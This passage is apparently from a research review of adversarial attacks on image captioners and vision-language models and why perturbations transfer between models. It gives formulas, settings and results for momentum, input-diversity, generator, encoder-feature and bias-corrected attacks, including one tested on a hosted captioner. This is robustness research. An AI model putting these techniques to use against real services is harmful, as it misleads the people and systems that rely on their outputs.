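Both improvements to BIM came from work on image classifiers. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, replaced the current gradient with a running total of all the gradients so far:

gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇ₓL(xₖ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₖ, y)‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = Clip{ xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁) }

The decay factor μ sets how much of the previous gradient total is kept at each step. With μ = 0, the attack is BIM. Dong and colleagues divide each gradient by its L1 norm because gradients vary greatly in size from step to step, and a single large one could otherwise dominate the total.

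Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel value is 5, −4, 5 and −4 millionths over four steps. BIM uses only the sign of each gradient, so it moves the value up, down, up and down, back to where it started. Momentum uses the sign of the running total instead. With μ = 1 the totals are 5, 1, 6 and 2 millionths, all positive, so the value rises at every step. Momentum prevents a reversal from changing the step's direction unless it outweighs the earlier gradients, and this can carry the attack past a poor local maximum.

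In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) randomly transformed the source model's input during the attack. Before each gradient computation, with a probability of 0.5, they resized the 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 329 × 329 and placed it at a random position on a 330 × 330 background of zeros. They then backpropagated through the resizing to the original pixels. The perturbation has to work at many sizes and positions, so it cannot depend as heavily on how exactly the pixels align with the source model's filters. Defenders had previously used the same random resizing to weaken attacks.

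On ImageNet the gains were large. With perturbations computed on Inception v3 and a budget of 15, Xie and colleagues measured how often each attack fooled Inception v4 and a ResNet with 152 layers:

| Attack | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 23.5% | 21.7% |
| BIM | 14.8% | 8.9% |
| BIM with input diversity | 35.5% | 21.4% |
| BIM with momentum | 36.6% | 27.5% |
| BIM with both | 63.9% | 47.9% |

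Together, the two changes more than quadrupled BIM's success rate on each victim model, and all four versions of BIM still fooled the source model 99.9% of the time. On the captioner, the two changes increased the drop in CIDEr only from 19.6% to 25.3%.

The two measures can't be compared directly, because a classifier's label either changes or doesn't, while CIDEr gives partial credit to a caption that gets some of the scene right. Wu and colleagues also don't report the decay factor, the resizing range or the number of steps, though BIM took 35 times as long as FGSM, which would fit a few dozen steps. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that input diversity can reduce transfer when the source model has had adversarial training, but nothing suggests that this Show-Attend-and-Tell model had it. One comparison with unstated settings is weak evidence that these methods help less on captioners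 in general.

### A network trained to produce perturbations

The strongest attack in the comparison uses a generator, a neural network that takes an image and outputs a perturbation in a single pass, rather than optimising each image separately. Wu and colleagues trained the generator on 6,000 Flickr8k images, using gradients from Show-Attend-and-Tell. Because it learns from many images, it should tend to produce patterns that work on more than one of them.

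Its training minimises a weighted sum:

L = L_feature + 1.5 · L_mismatch + 2 · L_language

L_feature is the cosine similarity between the encoder's features for the original image and for the perturbed one. It equals 1 when the two feature vectors point in the same direction, and minimising it pushes their directions further apart. L_language is the negative of the caption loss on the correct caption, so minimising it makes that caption less probable, as an untargeted FGSM or BIM attack would.

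L_mismatch requires two further networks. Wu and colleagues trained one to map images and the other to map captions into a shared 256-dimensional space, where an image lies close to its own captions. The local part of the loss compares each word's vector with an average of the image's region vectors, weighted towards the regions most similar to that word. The global part compares one vector for the whole image with one for the whole caption. Both networks stay fixed during the attack, while the generator learns to push the perturbed image away from its correct caption.

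Overlap scores such as BLEU and CIDEr could not fill this role. As Wu and colleagues point out, they are not differentiable.

To measure what each loss contributes, they retrained the generator with one loss at a time and attacked a Show-Attend-and-Tell model trained on another dataset, Flickr30k. The model's CIDEr score was 0.472 without an attack, 0.350 with the feature loss alone, 0.273 with the mismatch loss alone, 0.268 with the language loss alone and 0.224 with all three. The language loss, which is the ordinary caption loss, therefore produced 82% of the full drop by itself. FGSM and BIM can use the same loss, so much of the generator's advantage over them probably comes from training on thousands of images. However, the victim and source models had the same design in this test, and the other losses may matter more when the designs differ.

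The table shows how the generator's effect declined as the victim became less like the source.

| Victim | Training data | CIDEr before | CIDEr after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-Attend-and-Tell (source) | Flickr8k | 0.559 | 0.256 | 54% |
| Show-Attend-and-Tell | Flickr30k | 0.472 | 0.224 | 53% |
| Show-Attend-and-Tell | COCO | 1.021 | 0.535 | 48% |
| Three self-critical captioners | COCO | 1.044–1.172 | 0.663–0.735 | 37% each |
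| Two transformer-based captioners | COCO | 1.165–1.232 | 0.708–0.777 | 33–43% |

The attack lost little of its effect when the target model had different training data, and more when it had a different design. But even on the transformer-based captioners, it kept well over half of its white-box effect. Damaging the correct caption evidently transfers much more easily than forcing an exact target caption, as in Xu and colleagues' test.

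The wrong captions were mostly well formed. Wu and colleagues showed six of them to 40 people, who judged them grammatical and clear in 220 of 240 cases. Most of the objections concerned "a group of birds are sitting on a bed". Untargeted attacks therefore don't always produce broken sentences, although Xu and colleagues' untargeted attack had produced strings of repeated words. In another test, 69 of 70 people preferred the correct caption to the adversarial one. A commercial Chinese-language captioning service from Tencent described a perturbed photograph of a puppy on grass as a man on a path in the woods, but this is a single example.

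### Attacking the encoder's features

An attacker who has the victim model's encoder can use a feature loss without any decoder. In 2021, Aafaq and colleagues did this by choosing a target image rather than a target caption, then changing the source image until the encoder gave it features similar to the target's. The decoder then receives nearly the same input as it would for the target image, so it should write nearly the same caption.

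Aafaq and colleagues also trained a generator, which turns a fixed random pattern into a perturbation. They scale the perturbation by a factor ε and add it to the source image. A pretrained image network without its classification layer computes the features of the perturbed and target images, and training reduces the squared distance between the two sets of features. They call the design a generative adversarial network and the pretrained network its discriminator. The attacker needs the encoder, a target image and enough images of the source class to train the generator for 300 epochs, but doesn't need to know the decoder's weights, vocabulary or search method.

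In the table, the number before the slash is the share of COCO images that the captioner gave exactly the same caption as the target image. The number after the slash is the share whose caption scored above 0.15 on METEOR, an overlap score that also counts synonyms as matches. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, so the factors allow changes of about 6 to 38 brightness steps.

| ε | Show-and-Tell | Show-Attend-and-Tell |
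|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 31.9% / 71.3% | 39.3% / 74.6% |
| 0.1 | 47.7% / 79.2% | 49.7% / 82.3% |
| 0.2 | 55.6% / 84.6% | 57.2% / 88.4% |
| 0.3 | 64.1% / 90.1% | 66.7% / 95.3% |

Show-and-Tell and Show-Attend-and-Tell are almost equally vulnerable to the encoder attack, whereas Xu and colleagues' attack through the decoder worked far better on Show-Attend-and-Tell. Xu and colleagues attributed this to the long path in Show-and-Tell from later words back to the image. An encoder attack avoids that path, so the near-equal results support their explanation. Aafaq and colleagues interpret the results similarly.

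They also compare their method with Chen and colleagues' attacks on the classifier's label, which succeeded on at most 34.5% of images. They give their own success rate as 66.7%, but that is their result for Show-Attend-and-Tell, and the comparison is about Show-and-Tell, for which the correct figure is 64.1%. This is still far higher, even though it counts only exact captions, while Chen and colleagues accepted any word related to the target label. The features passed to the decoder are clearly a better target than the label.

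Knowing the encoder also helps a good deal with untargeted attacks. With ε = 0.05, Aafaq and colleagues lowered the CIDEr score (multiplied by 100) of a plain CNN and LSTM captioner from 77.0 to 23.6. This 69% drop required a smaller budget than the 16 steps Wu and colleagues used for transferred perturbations, which achieved drops of 33–43%. Aafaq and colleagues followed this with *Language Model Agnostic Gray-Box Adversarial Attack on Image Captioning* (2022).

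*Mimic and fool* looks for a second image whose features match those of the original, so that any model built on the same feature extractor produces the same or similar output for both.

Lapid and Sipper showed in 2023 that an attacker can fool a captioner without training a generator. They attacked ViT-GPT2, which combines a vision transformer with the language model GPT-2 and was the most used captioner on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They ran a version of PGD on each image, using only the encoder's weights and replacing the sign steps with Adam. The loss was based on the cosine similarity between the perturbed image's features and those of the original or a target image.

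They tested 1,000 Flickr30k images at each budget and scored captions with CLIP, where a lower score means a worse match.

| Budget | Untargeted, before and after | Targeted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.273 → 0.166 | 0.261 → 0.161 |
| 0.1 | 0.314 → 0.155 | 0.329 → 0.167 |
| 0.2 | 0.279 → 0.182 | 0.301 → 0.228 |
| 0.3 | 0.364 → 0.189 | 0.286 → 0.134 |

The attack lowered the score in all eight tests, but the figures do not show how its strength depends on the budget. The scores before the attack should not depend on the budget, yet they range from 0.261 to 0.364. With 1,000 images and a standard deviation of about 0.03, chance would move an average by only about 0.001, so something else must have differed between the tests. Lapid and Sipper suggest that large perturbations make the captioner "more cautious". A simpler possibility is that their penalty on the L2 norm kept the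 perturbations small even when the cap allowed larger ones.

A low targeted score shows that the caption no longer fits the original, but not that it fits the target. Lapid and Sipper say the model often produced the exact target caption, but they give no rate. Zeng, Wang and colleagues argue in *Ask, Attend, Attack* (2024) that grey-box attacks lose semantic information, which limits their use for targeted attacks. The results of Aafaq and colleagues are consistent with this, since even their largest perturbations gave exact captions on only two-thirds of images.

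Lapid and Sipper also uploaded perturbed images to the copy of ViT-GPT2 that Hugging Face hosts, and it produced the same wrong captions as their local copy. The perturbations therefore remained effective after whatever processing the service applies. Because both copies were the same model, the result does not show transfer between models.

### AICAttack and its gradient baselines

Some later researchers assumed that attacks transfer weakly between models and used this as a reason to avoid gradients. Li, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *AICAttack*, write that white-box attacks have "relatively weak transferability" and propose a black-box search that needs only the victim model's output captions.

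AICAttack begins with Show-Attend-and-Tell's attention maps, one for each word. It adds these up over the whole caption and takes the highest-scoring pixels as candidates. A procedure called differential evolution then chooses which of them to change and by how much. It keeps a population of possible perturbations and combines three of them to make each new one:

new = a + λ · (b − c)

Li and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so three perturbations that change a pixel's red value by 20, 40 and 10 produce a new one that changes it by 20 + 0.5 × (40 − 10) = 35. The search keeps the new perturbation if it gives a caption with a lower BLEU score. It changes 500 pixels on Show-Attend-and-Tell and 1,000 on BLIP, a pretrained vision-language model that uses larger images. Each pixel changes by up to 50 brightness steps.

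On 1,000 COCO images, the attacks lowered BLIP's BLEU-2 score, which uses single words and pairs, by the following amounts:

| Attack | Access to BLIP | Fall in BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AICAttack | Captions only | 0.104 |
| GEM | White-box | 0.093 |
| Show-and-Fool | White-box | 0.086 |
| AICAttack's search on randomly chosen pixels | Captions only | 0.073 |
| FGSM | White-box | 0.056 |
| PGD | White-box | 0.042 |

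FGSM and PGD had BLIP's exact gradients, yet they did worse than a search that picked its pixels at random. The most likely reason is that Li and colleagues gave them a poor loss, which they describe as the decrease in BLEU score. BLEU depends on the words the captioner chooses, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined where a word changes. To get a usable gradient, an attacker has to substitute a differentiable loss, such as the caption loss. Show-and-Fool and GEM use losses of that kind, and both came much closer to AICAttack's results.

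The perturbation limits also differed. FGSM and PGD could change a pixel value by at most 8 intensity levels, and only within the part of the image selected by an attention-based mask. AICAttack could change its pixels by up to 50 levels. If the mask had also limited FGSM and PGD to 1,000 pixels, the largest possible L2 norm of their perturbations would have been less than a sixth of AICAttack's. FGSM and PGD also lose much of their strength when they can change fewer pixels.

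Researchers who test defences treat such results as a warning. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises them to check that white-box attacks beat black-box ones, since an attacker with full access can do everything that one without it can. If a black-box attack wins, that suggests the gradient attack could be stronger. The rule doesn't strictly apply when the attacks have different budgets, as they do here, because FGSM and PGD were not allowed a change of 50 steps.

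PGD's weaker result than FGSM's is harder to explain, since both attacks had the same budget of 8. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists one-step attacks outperforming iterative ones, with white-box access, as a sign that the iterative attack has become stuck. The usual cause is a defence that distorts the gradient, but BLIP had no defence here, so the problem is probably the attack's loss function or settings.

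Later results show that gradient attacks can be much stronger. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, attacked BLIP-2, BLIP's successor, through its vision encoder alone. They used 250 Adam steps to change the encoder's attention and move its output away from the original. With the perturbation capped at 8/255, BLEU-2 on COCO fell from 0.621 to 0.200 and CIDEr from 1.291 to 0.072. The 0.42 fall in BLEU-2 is ten times what PGD achieved on BLIP, even though PGD had the same cap and more access to the model. *VEAttack* (2025), which also attacks only the encoder, reduced the BLEU-4 score of the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 on COCO by 86.7%. These models differ from BLIP, but differences between captioners are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

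Li and colleagues tested transfer separately by computing perturbations on Show-Attend-and-Tell and applying them to three newer captioners: mPLUG and BLIP-2, both pretrained vision-language models, and ExpansionNet v2. They report that AICAttack transferred best of the five attacks they compared on COCO and Flickr8k images. They show the drops in BLEU-2 only as bar charts, without stating the values.

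The ranking is hard to attribute to the absence of gradients, because Show-and-Fool and GEM both penalise large perturbations, and Chen and colleagues had found that transfer improves greatly with perturbation size. Li and colleagues also needed a control, like Wu and colleagues' random noise, to separate the effect of their search from the effect of damaging the most important part of the picture. They could have recoloured the same 500 pixels at random, for example.

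## 2016–2026: Explanations of weak transfer

The share of perturbations that transfer between image classifiers can range from a few percent to almost 100%, according to Kurakin and colleagues' report on the 2017 competition. Researchers have proposed several explanations, mostly from experiments on classifiers. Some explain why separately trained models share weaknesses at all, and others why an attack weakens when transferred between them. Most should also apply to a captioner's encoder, which is the same kind of network as a classifier. The decoder adds other causes of weak transfer, but there is much less evidence for them.

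### Gradient alignment

In the earlier FGSM example, the source model's gradient was (3, −1, 2, −2) and the budget was 0.1, so the attack changed the four pixel values by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1). The table shows how this step affects two other models with different gradients.

| Model | Gradient | Change in loss from the source's step | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | (3, −1, 2, −2) | +0.8 | 0.8 |
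| Victim A | (2, 1, 1, −2) | +0.4 | 0.6 |
| Victim B | (−1, 2, 1, 1) | −0.3 | 0.5 |

Victim A's gradient has the same sign as the source's for three of the four values, and the transferred step raises the loss by two-thirds of the largest possible amount. For victim B, only one sign matches, so the step lowers the loss and makes the correct label more likely.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a general rule. Write ĝ for the source's gradient and g for the victim's. Under an L2 budget of ε, the best single step points along the gradient. A white-box attack therefore raises the victim's loss by about ε‖g‖, while a step computed on the source raises it by about ε(ĝ · g)/‖ĝ‖. Dividing the second by the first gives

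R = (ĝ · g) / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖)

The cosine of the angle between the source's and the victim's gradients is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are orthogonal, and negative if the step works against the attacker. In the example, it is 0.82 for victim A and −0.45 for victim B.

Demontis and colleagues tested the rule on linear classifiers, support vector machines and small neural networks that distinguished handwritten eights from nines. They trained the source and victim models on separate sets of 5,900 images. The better two models' gradients aligned, the more similar their perturbations were, and the closer the error rate under a transferred attack came to the error rate under a white-box attack. Results were similar for Android malware classifiers.

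Besides alignment, transfer depended on the size of the victim's gradient and the choice of source. A victim with a large gradient is easier to attack from any source, because its loss can rise further. Strongly regularised models, whose training penalises complexity, were better sources than less regularised models of the same design. Training the source on only a fifth of the data barely weakened the attack. Demontis and colleagues explain that the loss surface of a simpler model changes less from one training set to another, so a maximum found on it is more likely to exist on other models too.

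These extra factors are needed because the cosine at a given image is the same whichever model is the source. Alignment at the original image therefore cannot explain why Xu and colleagues' attacks transferred more often from Show-Attend-and-Tell to the self-critical captioner than the reverse.

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, published two years before the rule, provides the strongest evidence against it. The paper compared the gradients of five ImageNet classifiers and found cosines close to 0 for every pair of different models, yet attacks still transferred between them. The test used 100 images that all five models classified correctly. After the attack moved the pixels along the source model's gradient, typically by about 23 brightness steps, the other models classified only 7–25% of the images correctly.

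A cosine close to 0 can be enough for transfer if the perturbation is large. For 224 × 224 colour images, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in magnitude, so a value of 0.05 would be far above chance. At 0.05, a transferred perturbation of 23 steps would have roughly the same effect as a white-box perturbation of 1.2 steps. The same experiments found that white-box perturbations of less than 2 steps could fool the source model, so the two results are compatible. A transferred perturbation of 8 steps, a common budget in later work, would be equivalent to a white-box perturbation of only 0.4 steps.

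This calculation assumes that the loss stays linear, but it does not over such distances. For a photograph of an anemone fish, the study plotted each model's predictions on a plane defined by VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. The regions in which the five models recognised the fish had very similar boundaries. These boundaries were closer to the original image along the gradient than along the random direction. They were also closer in the direction opposite to the gradient, even though the loss at first falls there. The models' boundaries were evidently more alike than their gradients at the original image suggest, though the plots show only one image.

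The models agreed less beyond the boundaries. The three ResNets all mistook the fish for an orange at first, but even they predicted different labels further from the original image. Each plane contained at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, so a single step along it could reach few targets. When the attack used many steps to reach a chosen label, other models output that label for only 0–4% of the images. A captioner has far more than 1,000 possible outputs, so agreement on one exact output is even less likely.

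### Shared adversarial directions

FGSM finds one direction in which a perturbation fools the source model, but there are usually many others. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues counted how many mutually orthogonal directions fool the source model and how many of these also fool a second model.

If a direction has a cosine of α with the gradient, a step along it raises the loss by α times as much as an equal step along the gradient. The squared cosines of mutually orthogonal directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² of them can each have a cosine of at least α. For example, if a fifth of the gradient's effect is enough to fool the model, there can be up to 25 such directions.

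For two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a search found an average of 44.28 orthogonal directions that fooled the source, and 24.87 of these also fooled the victim. For two convolutional networks, the averages were 15.18 and 2.24. Random mixtures of the source's directions fooled the victim in 89% of cases for the fully connected pair and 63% for the convolutional pair. The perturbations had an L2 norm of up to 5, which is large for MNIST's 784-pixel images. At that maximum, a perturbation spread evenly over the image changes each pixel by about 46 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale.

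Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far an image has to move before a model changes its label. In the adversarial direction, one neural network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the original image, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. A perturbation that barely fools the source model may therefore need to be slightly larger to fool the victim as well. Adversarial training moved the second boundary, but only to an average of 0.63 from the first.

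The short distance between boundaries helps explain why perturbation size mattered so much in Chen and colleagues' test. With a low weight on the caption loss, Show-and-Fool tends to stop soon after the source model produces the target caption. Demontis and colleagues draw the same distinction between attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation and attacks that use the whole budget to make the error as confident as possible, which transfer better.

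Accurate models that are easy to attack do not always share adversarial directions. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to distinguish images of threes from sevens. Both were more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of attacks transferred between them. They then added an artificial clue to the images by giving two central pixels opposite signs in every three and the same sign in every seven. A linear classifier cannot use this clue because neither pixel is informative by itself, but a quadratic classifier can multiply the two values.

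After the classifiers were trained on the altered images, changing the signs of the central pixels fooled the quadratic classifier, while a normal gradient attack could still fool the linear one. Neither of these small perturbations transferred to the other classifier. The dataset is contrived, but it shows that attacks transfer only between models that use similar information.

### Shared predictive features

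Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attacks exploit patterns that help to predict the label but that small perturbations can reverse. In their theory, models trained on similar data learn many of the same patterns, so an attack on one model also affects others.

Their definition covers a task with two labels, y = 1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero. It is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, meaning that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation within the budget for every image:

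average over (x, y) of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. Training a classifier for accuracy alone does not favor robust features over non-robust ones.

To show that non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed every training image until a standard classifier gave it a new label, then replaced the correct label with the new one. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", although people would still see a dog. They trained a new classifier on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

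| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new label fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, every dog has the label "cat", so visible dog features lead the classifier to the wrong answer. It can learn to recognise real cats only from what the perturbations added.

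To study transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images of this last type, perturbed with a ResNet-50, and measured each design's accuracy on normal images. Attacks from a normal ResNet-50 transferred more often to the designs that learned more from the perturbations. Weak transfer would then mean that the victim's and source's designs rely on different non-robust features. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment covered just five designs and some other property of the designs could affect both measurements.

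*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of two objections published in August 2019, showed that perturbations can also add faint robust features. In the experiment with random labels, these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. These traces matter less in the transfer experiment, where the robust features in the images mostly pointed to the wrong class.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fool one model but do not transfer, and from which another model cannot learn anything useful. Some attacks therefore exploit quirks of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, and they interpret the result as support for their view that transfer depends on features shared between models, since the perturbations without such features failed to transfer. Together, the two results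 suggest that an ordinary perturbation can contain a part that exploits shared features and a part that works only on the source model.

The line between robust and non-robust features may also be less sharp than the definition implies. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones, and uses this idea to build targeted attacks that transfer well. This fits earlier work, listed in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), in which perturbations computed on adversarially trained models usually transferred better than those computed on normally trained ones.

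### Overfitting to the source model

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio suggested in 2016 that iterative attacks overfit to the source model. A model overfits in training when it learns accidental details of its training images, and an iterative attack could similarly exploit details of the source model's loss surface that other models lack. In the anemone fish plots, for example, VGG-16 had a small hole inside the region where it recognised the fish, and the other four models did not. A perturbation that ended in this hole would fool only VGG-16.

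If perturbations transfer poorly because they overfit the source model, attacking several source models at once should help, just as more training data helps a classifier. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* tested this by optimising a perturbation against the average output probabilities of four classifiers and trying it on a fifth. For untargeted attacks, the fifth model's accuracy fell to 0–6%, compared with 5–39% when the perturbation came from a single source. The four-model perturbations were also smaller, with a typical change of about 17 brightness steps instead of 23.

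The share of target labels that transferred rose from at most 4% to between 11% and 46%. These targeted perturbations were larger than the single-source ones (about 30 steps against 23), but enlarging the single-source perturbations had not improved transfer. The results support the overfitting explanation, but they do not show that the number of steps causes the overfitting.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* attributes weak transfer to the later steps of iterative attacks. It proposes that gradients computed near the original image transfer best because all the models were trained on natural images, and that models respond less consistently as the image becomes less natural. Making the early steps larger than the later ones raised the success rate on other models by about 3 percentage points, but the attack still transferred less well than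 FGSM.

Zhang and colleagues offer a more precise account based on interactions between perturbed parts of the image. They divide the perturbation into regions and write v(S) for the rise in loss when the attacker perturbs only the regions in a set S. The interaction between regions a and b is

I(a, b) = average over S of { [v(S with a and b) − v(S with a)] − [v(S with b) − v(S)] }

The average is over sets of the other regions. The expression in braces is the increase in loss from perturbing b when a is also perturbed, minus the increase when a is not. Suppose there are only two regions, and perturbing either one alone raises the loss by 1, while perturbing both raises it by 3. The interaction is then (3 − 1) − (1 − 0) = 1. If the loss were linear, every interaction would be zero.

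FGSM does not account for how pixel changes combine, whereas an iterative attack can build on combinations that happen to work on the source model. Zhang and colleagues prove that multi-step attacks generally produce larger interactions between pixel changes than single-step attacks do, and that multi-step perturbations transfer less well. They explain the link between larger interactions and weaker transfer by noting that different networks may rank different wrong classes second.

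They also show that twelve methods for improving transfer, including momentum, reduce these interactions. Adding a penalty on interactions to the attack's loss improved transfer further. This is better evidence than a correlation because the penalty acts on the proposed cause. The explanation also fits Kurakin and colleagues' finding that photographing or compressing an image undoes iterative perturbations more easily than FGSM ones.

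In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, seven-step PGD attacks transferred much better than FGSM attacks, so the theorem cannot mean that more steps always reduce transfer. For targeted attacks, Zhao and colleagues (2021) found in *On Success and Simplicity* that transfer improves with enough iterations and a suitable loss, which suggests that some earlier attacks had stopped too soon.

Step size also complicates the comparison. Many researchers divide the perturbation budget by the number of steps, so an attack with more steps also takes smaller ones. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) kept the step size large and increased only the number of steps. For example, with steps of 1.6 on the 0 to 255 scale, the perturbation reached its limit after ten steps, but the attack continued to 50. Clipping cancelled any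 change beyond the limit, but other changes to pixel values were still possible.

The extra steps improved the transfer of an attack that already used momentum, input diversity and a technique that makes perturbations less sensitive to shifts of the image, all of which are meant to reduce overfitting. The result therefore shows that many steps are harmless, or even useful, once the attack has some protection against overfitting. It does not show that they help plain BIM, which has no such protection.

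### Bias specific to the source model

The most recent explanation comes from research on models that connect images and text. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that part of every perturbation depends on the source model's biases and hardly at all on the image.

Yu and colleagues computed perturbations on a version of CLIP with a vision transformer, using normal photographs, random noise, and the average of all the images in the dataset. The last two contain almost no recognisable content. They optimised the perturbations to make the model's representation of the image less similar to that of the caption. Perturbations from all three kinds of input fooled the source model when added to normal photographs.

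The perturbations differed in how well they transferred. Those from noise or the average image lost more of their effect on ALBEF and TCL, which combine image and text features differently from CLIP, but kept more of it on a second version of CLIP with a convolutional encoder. The cosines between the models' gradients showed the same pattern. CLIP models appear to share weaknesses that do not depend on what the image shows, even if their encoders are different types of network.

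To correct for this bias, Yu and colleagues compute two gradients at each step. The main gradient comes from a perturbation optimised on the photograph, and the reference gradient from one optimised on the average image with a little added noise. They then subtract most of the part of the main gradient that points in the same direction as the reference gradient:

corrected = main − 0.9 · c · reference, with c = max(main · reference, 0) / ‖reference‖²

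If the main gradient is (3, 1) and the reference gradient is (2, 0), then c = 6/4 = 1.5, and the corrected gradient is (3, 1) − 0.9 · 1.5 · (2, 0) = (0.3, 1). The attack adds this corrected gradient to the gradient at the current image and, like BIM, follows the sign of the result. The attack also changes one word of the caption.

Yu and colleagues tested the attack on image–text retrieval with a budget of 8/255. When built on CLIP with the vision transformer, the attack made ALBEF's top-ranked caption wrong for 61.5% of the photographs ALBEF had originally matched correctly, compared with 51.8% for the best earlier attack and 3.3% for plain PGD. When built on TCL, however, the corrected attack succeeded against ALBEF 93.4% of the time, compared with 98.7% for an earlier attack. TCL and ALBEF are closely related, so the correction may have removed a bias that both share.

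The gap between the new attack and PGD overstates the effect of the correction, because PGD changes only the image and the new attack also changes the caption. In transfer from ALBEF to the CLIP vision transformer, an attack that changed only the caption succeeded in 29.6% of cases, while PGD succeeded in 11.0%. A captioning model receives no caption as input, so only the change to the image matters. Yu and colleagues also gave perturbed images from the retrieval attack to a captioning model, and its CIDEr score (multiplied by 100) fell from 133.3 to 56.3. The image perturbation therefore transferred from retrieval to captioning, although earlier attacks without the correction also lowered captioning scores.

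### Changing pixels and changing features

All these attacks change the pixels, but an attacker with full access to a model could also change its internal features directly. Feature changes should transfer less, because two models can give the same outputs for the same images and still represent those images differently.

Suppose a captioner's encoder produces two numbers, and the decoder writes "dog" if the first is larger and "cat" if the second is. A second captioner works the same way but stores the two numbers in the opposite order.

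| | First captioner | Second captioner |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | (3, 1), "dog" | (1, 3), "dog" |
| After a pixel change that lowers the dog feature by 3 | (0, 1), "cat" | (1, 0), "cat" |
| After adding (−3, 0) directly to the features | (0, 1), "cat" | (−2, 3), "dog" |

The pixel change transfers perfectly because each pixel has the same meaning in both models. Adding the vector to the second captioner's features fails and makes it more confident in "dog". Real networks differ in more complicated ways than the order of their features, but nothing in normal training forces two networks to use the same feature coordinates.

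The encoder attacks of Aafaq and colleagues and of Lapid and Sipper lie between these two cases. They change pixels, but measure success by the distance or angle between feature vectors. Reordering or rotating all the features leaves distances and angles unchanged, so such an attack does not require the victim to use the same coordinates, though the same images must have similar features in both models. This is an inference from the geometry, and the encoder-attack experiments described earlier do not test it, because they attacked captioners through their own encoders.

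### Causes particular to captioners

The gradient of the caption loss depends on both parts of the captioner. Write J for the matrix of rates at which each encoder feature changes with each pixel value, and h for the gradient of the loss with respect to the features. The chain rule gives

∇ₓL = Jᵀh

A different encoder changes J, and a different decoder changes h. Either can turn the gradient in a new direction and weaken transfer.

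The encoder's effect on transfer is well established for classifiers, which are essentially an encoder with a scoring layer. In the 2026 benchmark described earlier, perturbations computed on a ResNet-50 fooled other convolutional networks far more often than they fooled a vision transformer. The encoder probably has the same effect in captioners, but researchers have inferred this from tests that changed several things at once. Wu and colleagues' attack weakened more when the victim model had a different design, but such a model can differ in its encoder, decoder and training method. A clean test would replace only the encoder and keep the decoder's design fixed.

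Two captioners with the same encoder can also respond to different perturbations. If the source's caption loss depends mainly on one group of features and the victim's on another, the attack uses its perturbation budget to change the first group and affects the second only incidentally. This is plausible for Show-and-Tell and Show-Attend-and-Tell, because Show-and-Tell uses a single summary of the image and Show-Attend-and-Tell uses features for separate regions.

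The evidence on this route from features to decoder is stronger than the evidence on the other decoder causes, but it comes from attacks that did not have to transfer. In Xu and colleagues' white-box tests, attacking the encoder largely removed the gap between the two captioners, which suggests that the route affects how easily an attacker can control the caption. The route may also weaken transfer, but this is an inference.

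Word-by-word generation should hinder transfer most in targeted attacks. For the target "A cat laying in a sink", the attacker computes the gradient for "laying" with "A cat" as the preceding words. If the victim model starts with "There is" instead, the attacker has optimised the later words for a different opening. One different early word can therefore keep the victim from producing the rest of the target, even if the perturbation has made the victim's features resemble those of a cat in a sink.

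For an untargeted attack, the same dependence may help, since one wrong word can lead the victim model to generate more wrong words. Researchers could measure both effects by giving the victim's decoder the first words of the target caption and checking the probability of the next one. Both early transfer tests compared only finished captions.

Differences in vocabulary can also block a targeted attack, because the victim model cannot output a word it lacks. How often this happened is unknown. It probably explains little of Xu and colleagues' result, because all their captioners were trained on COCO captions. Untargeted attacks do not have this limit, and Wu and colleagues' attack lost little strength against a victim with the same design trained on a different set of captions. That comparison comes closest to isolating a single cause, although the training images differed as well as the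 vocabulary. Current models build words from fragments, so missing words should rarely be an obstacle.

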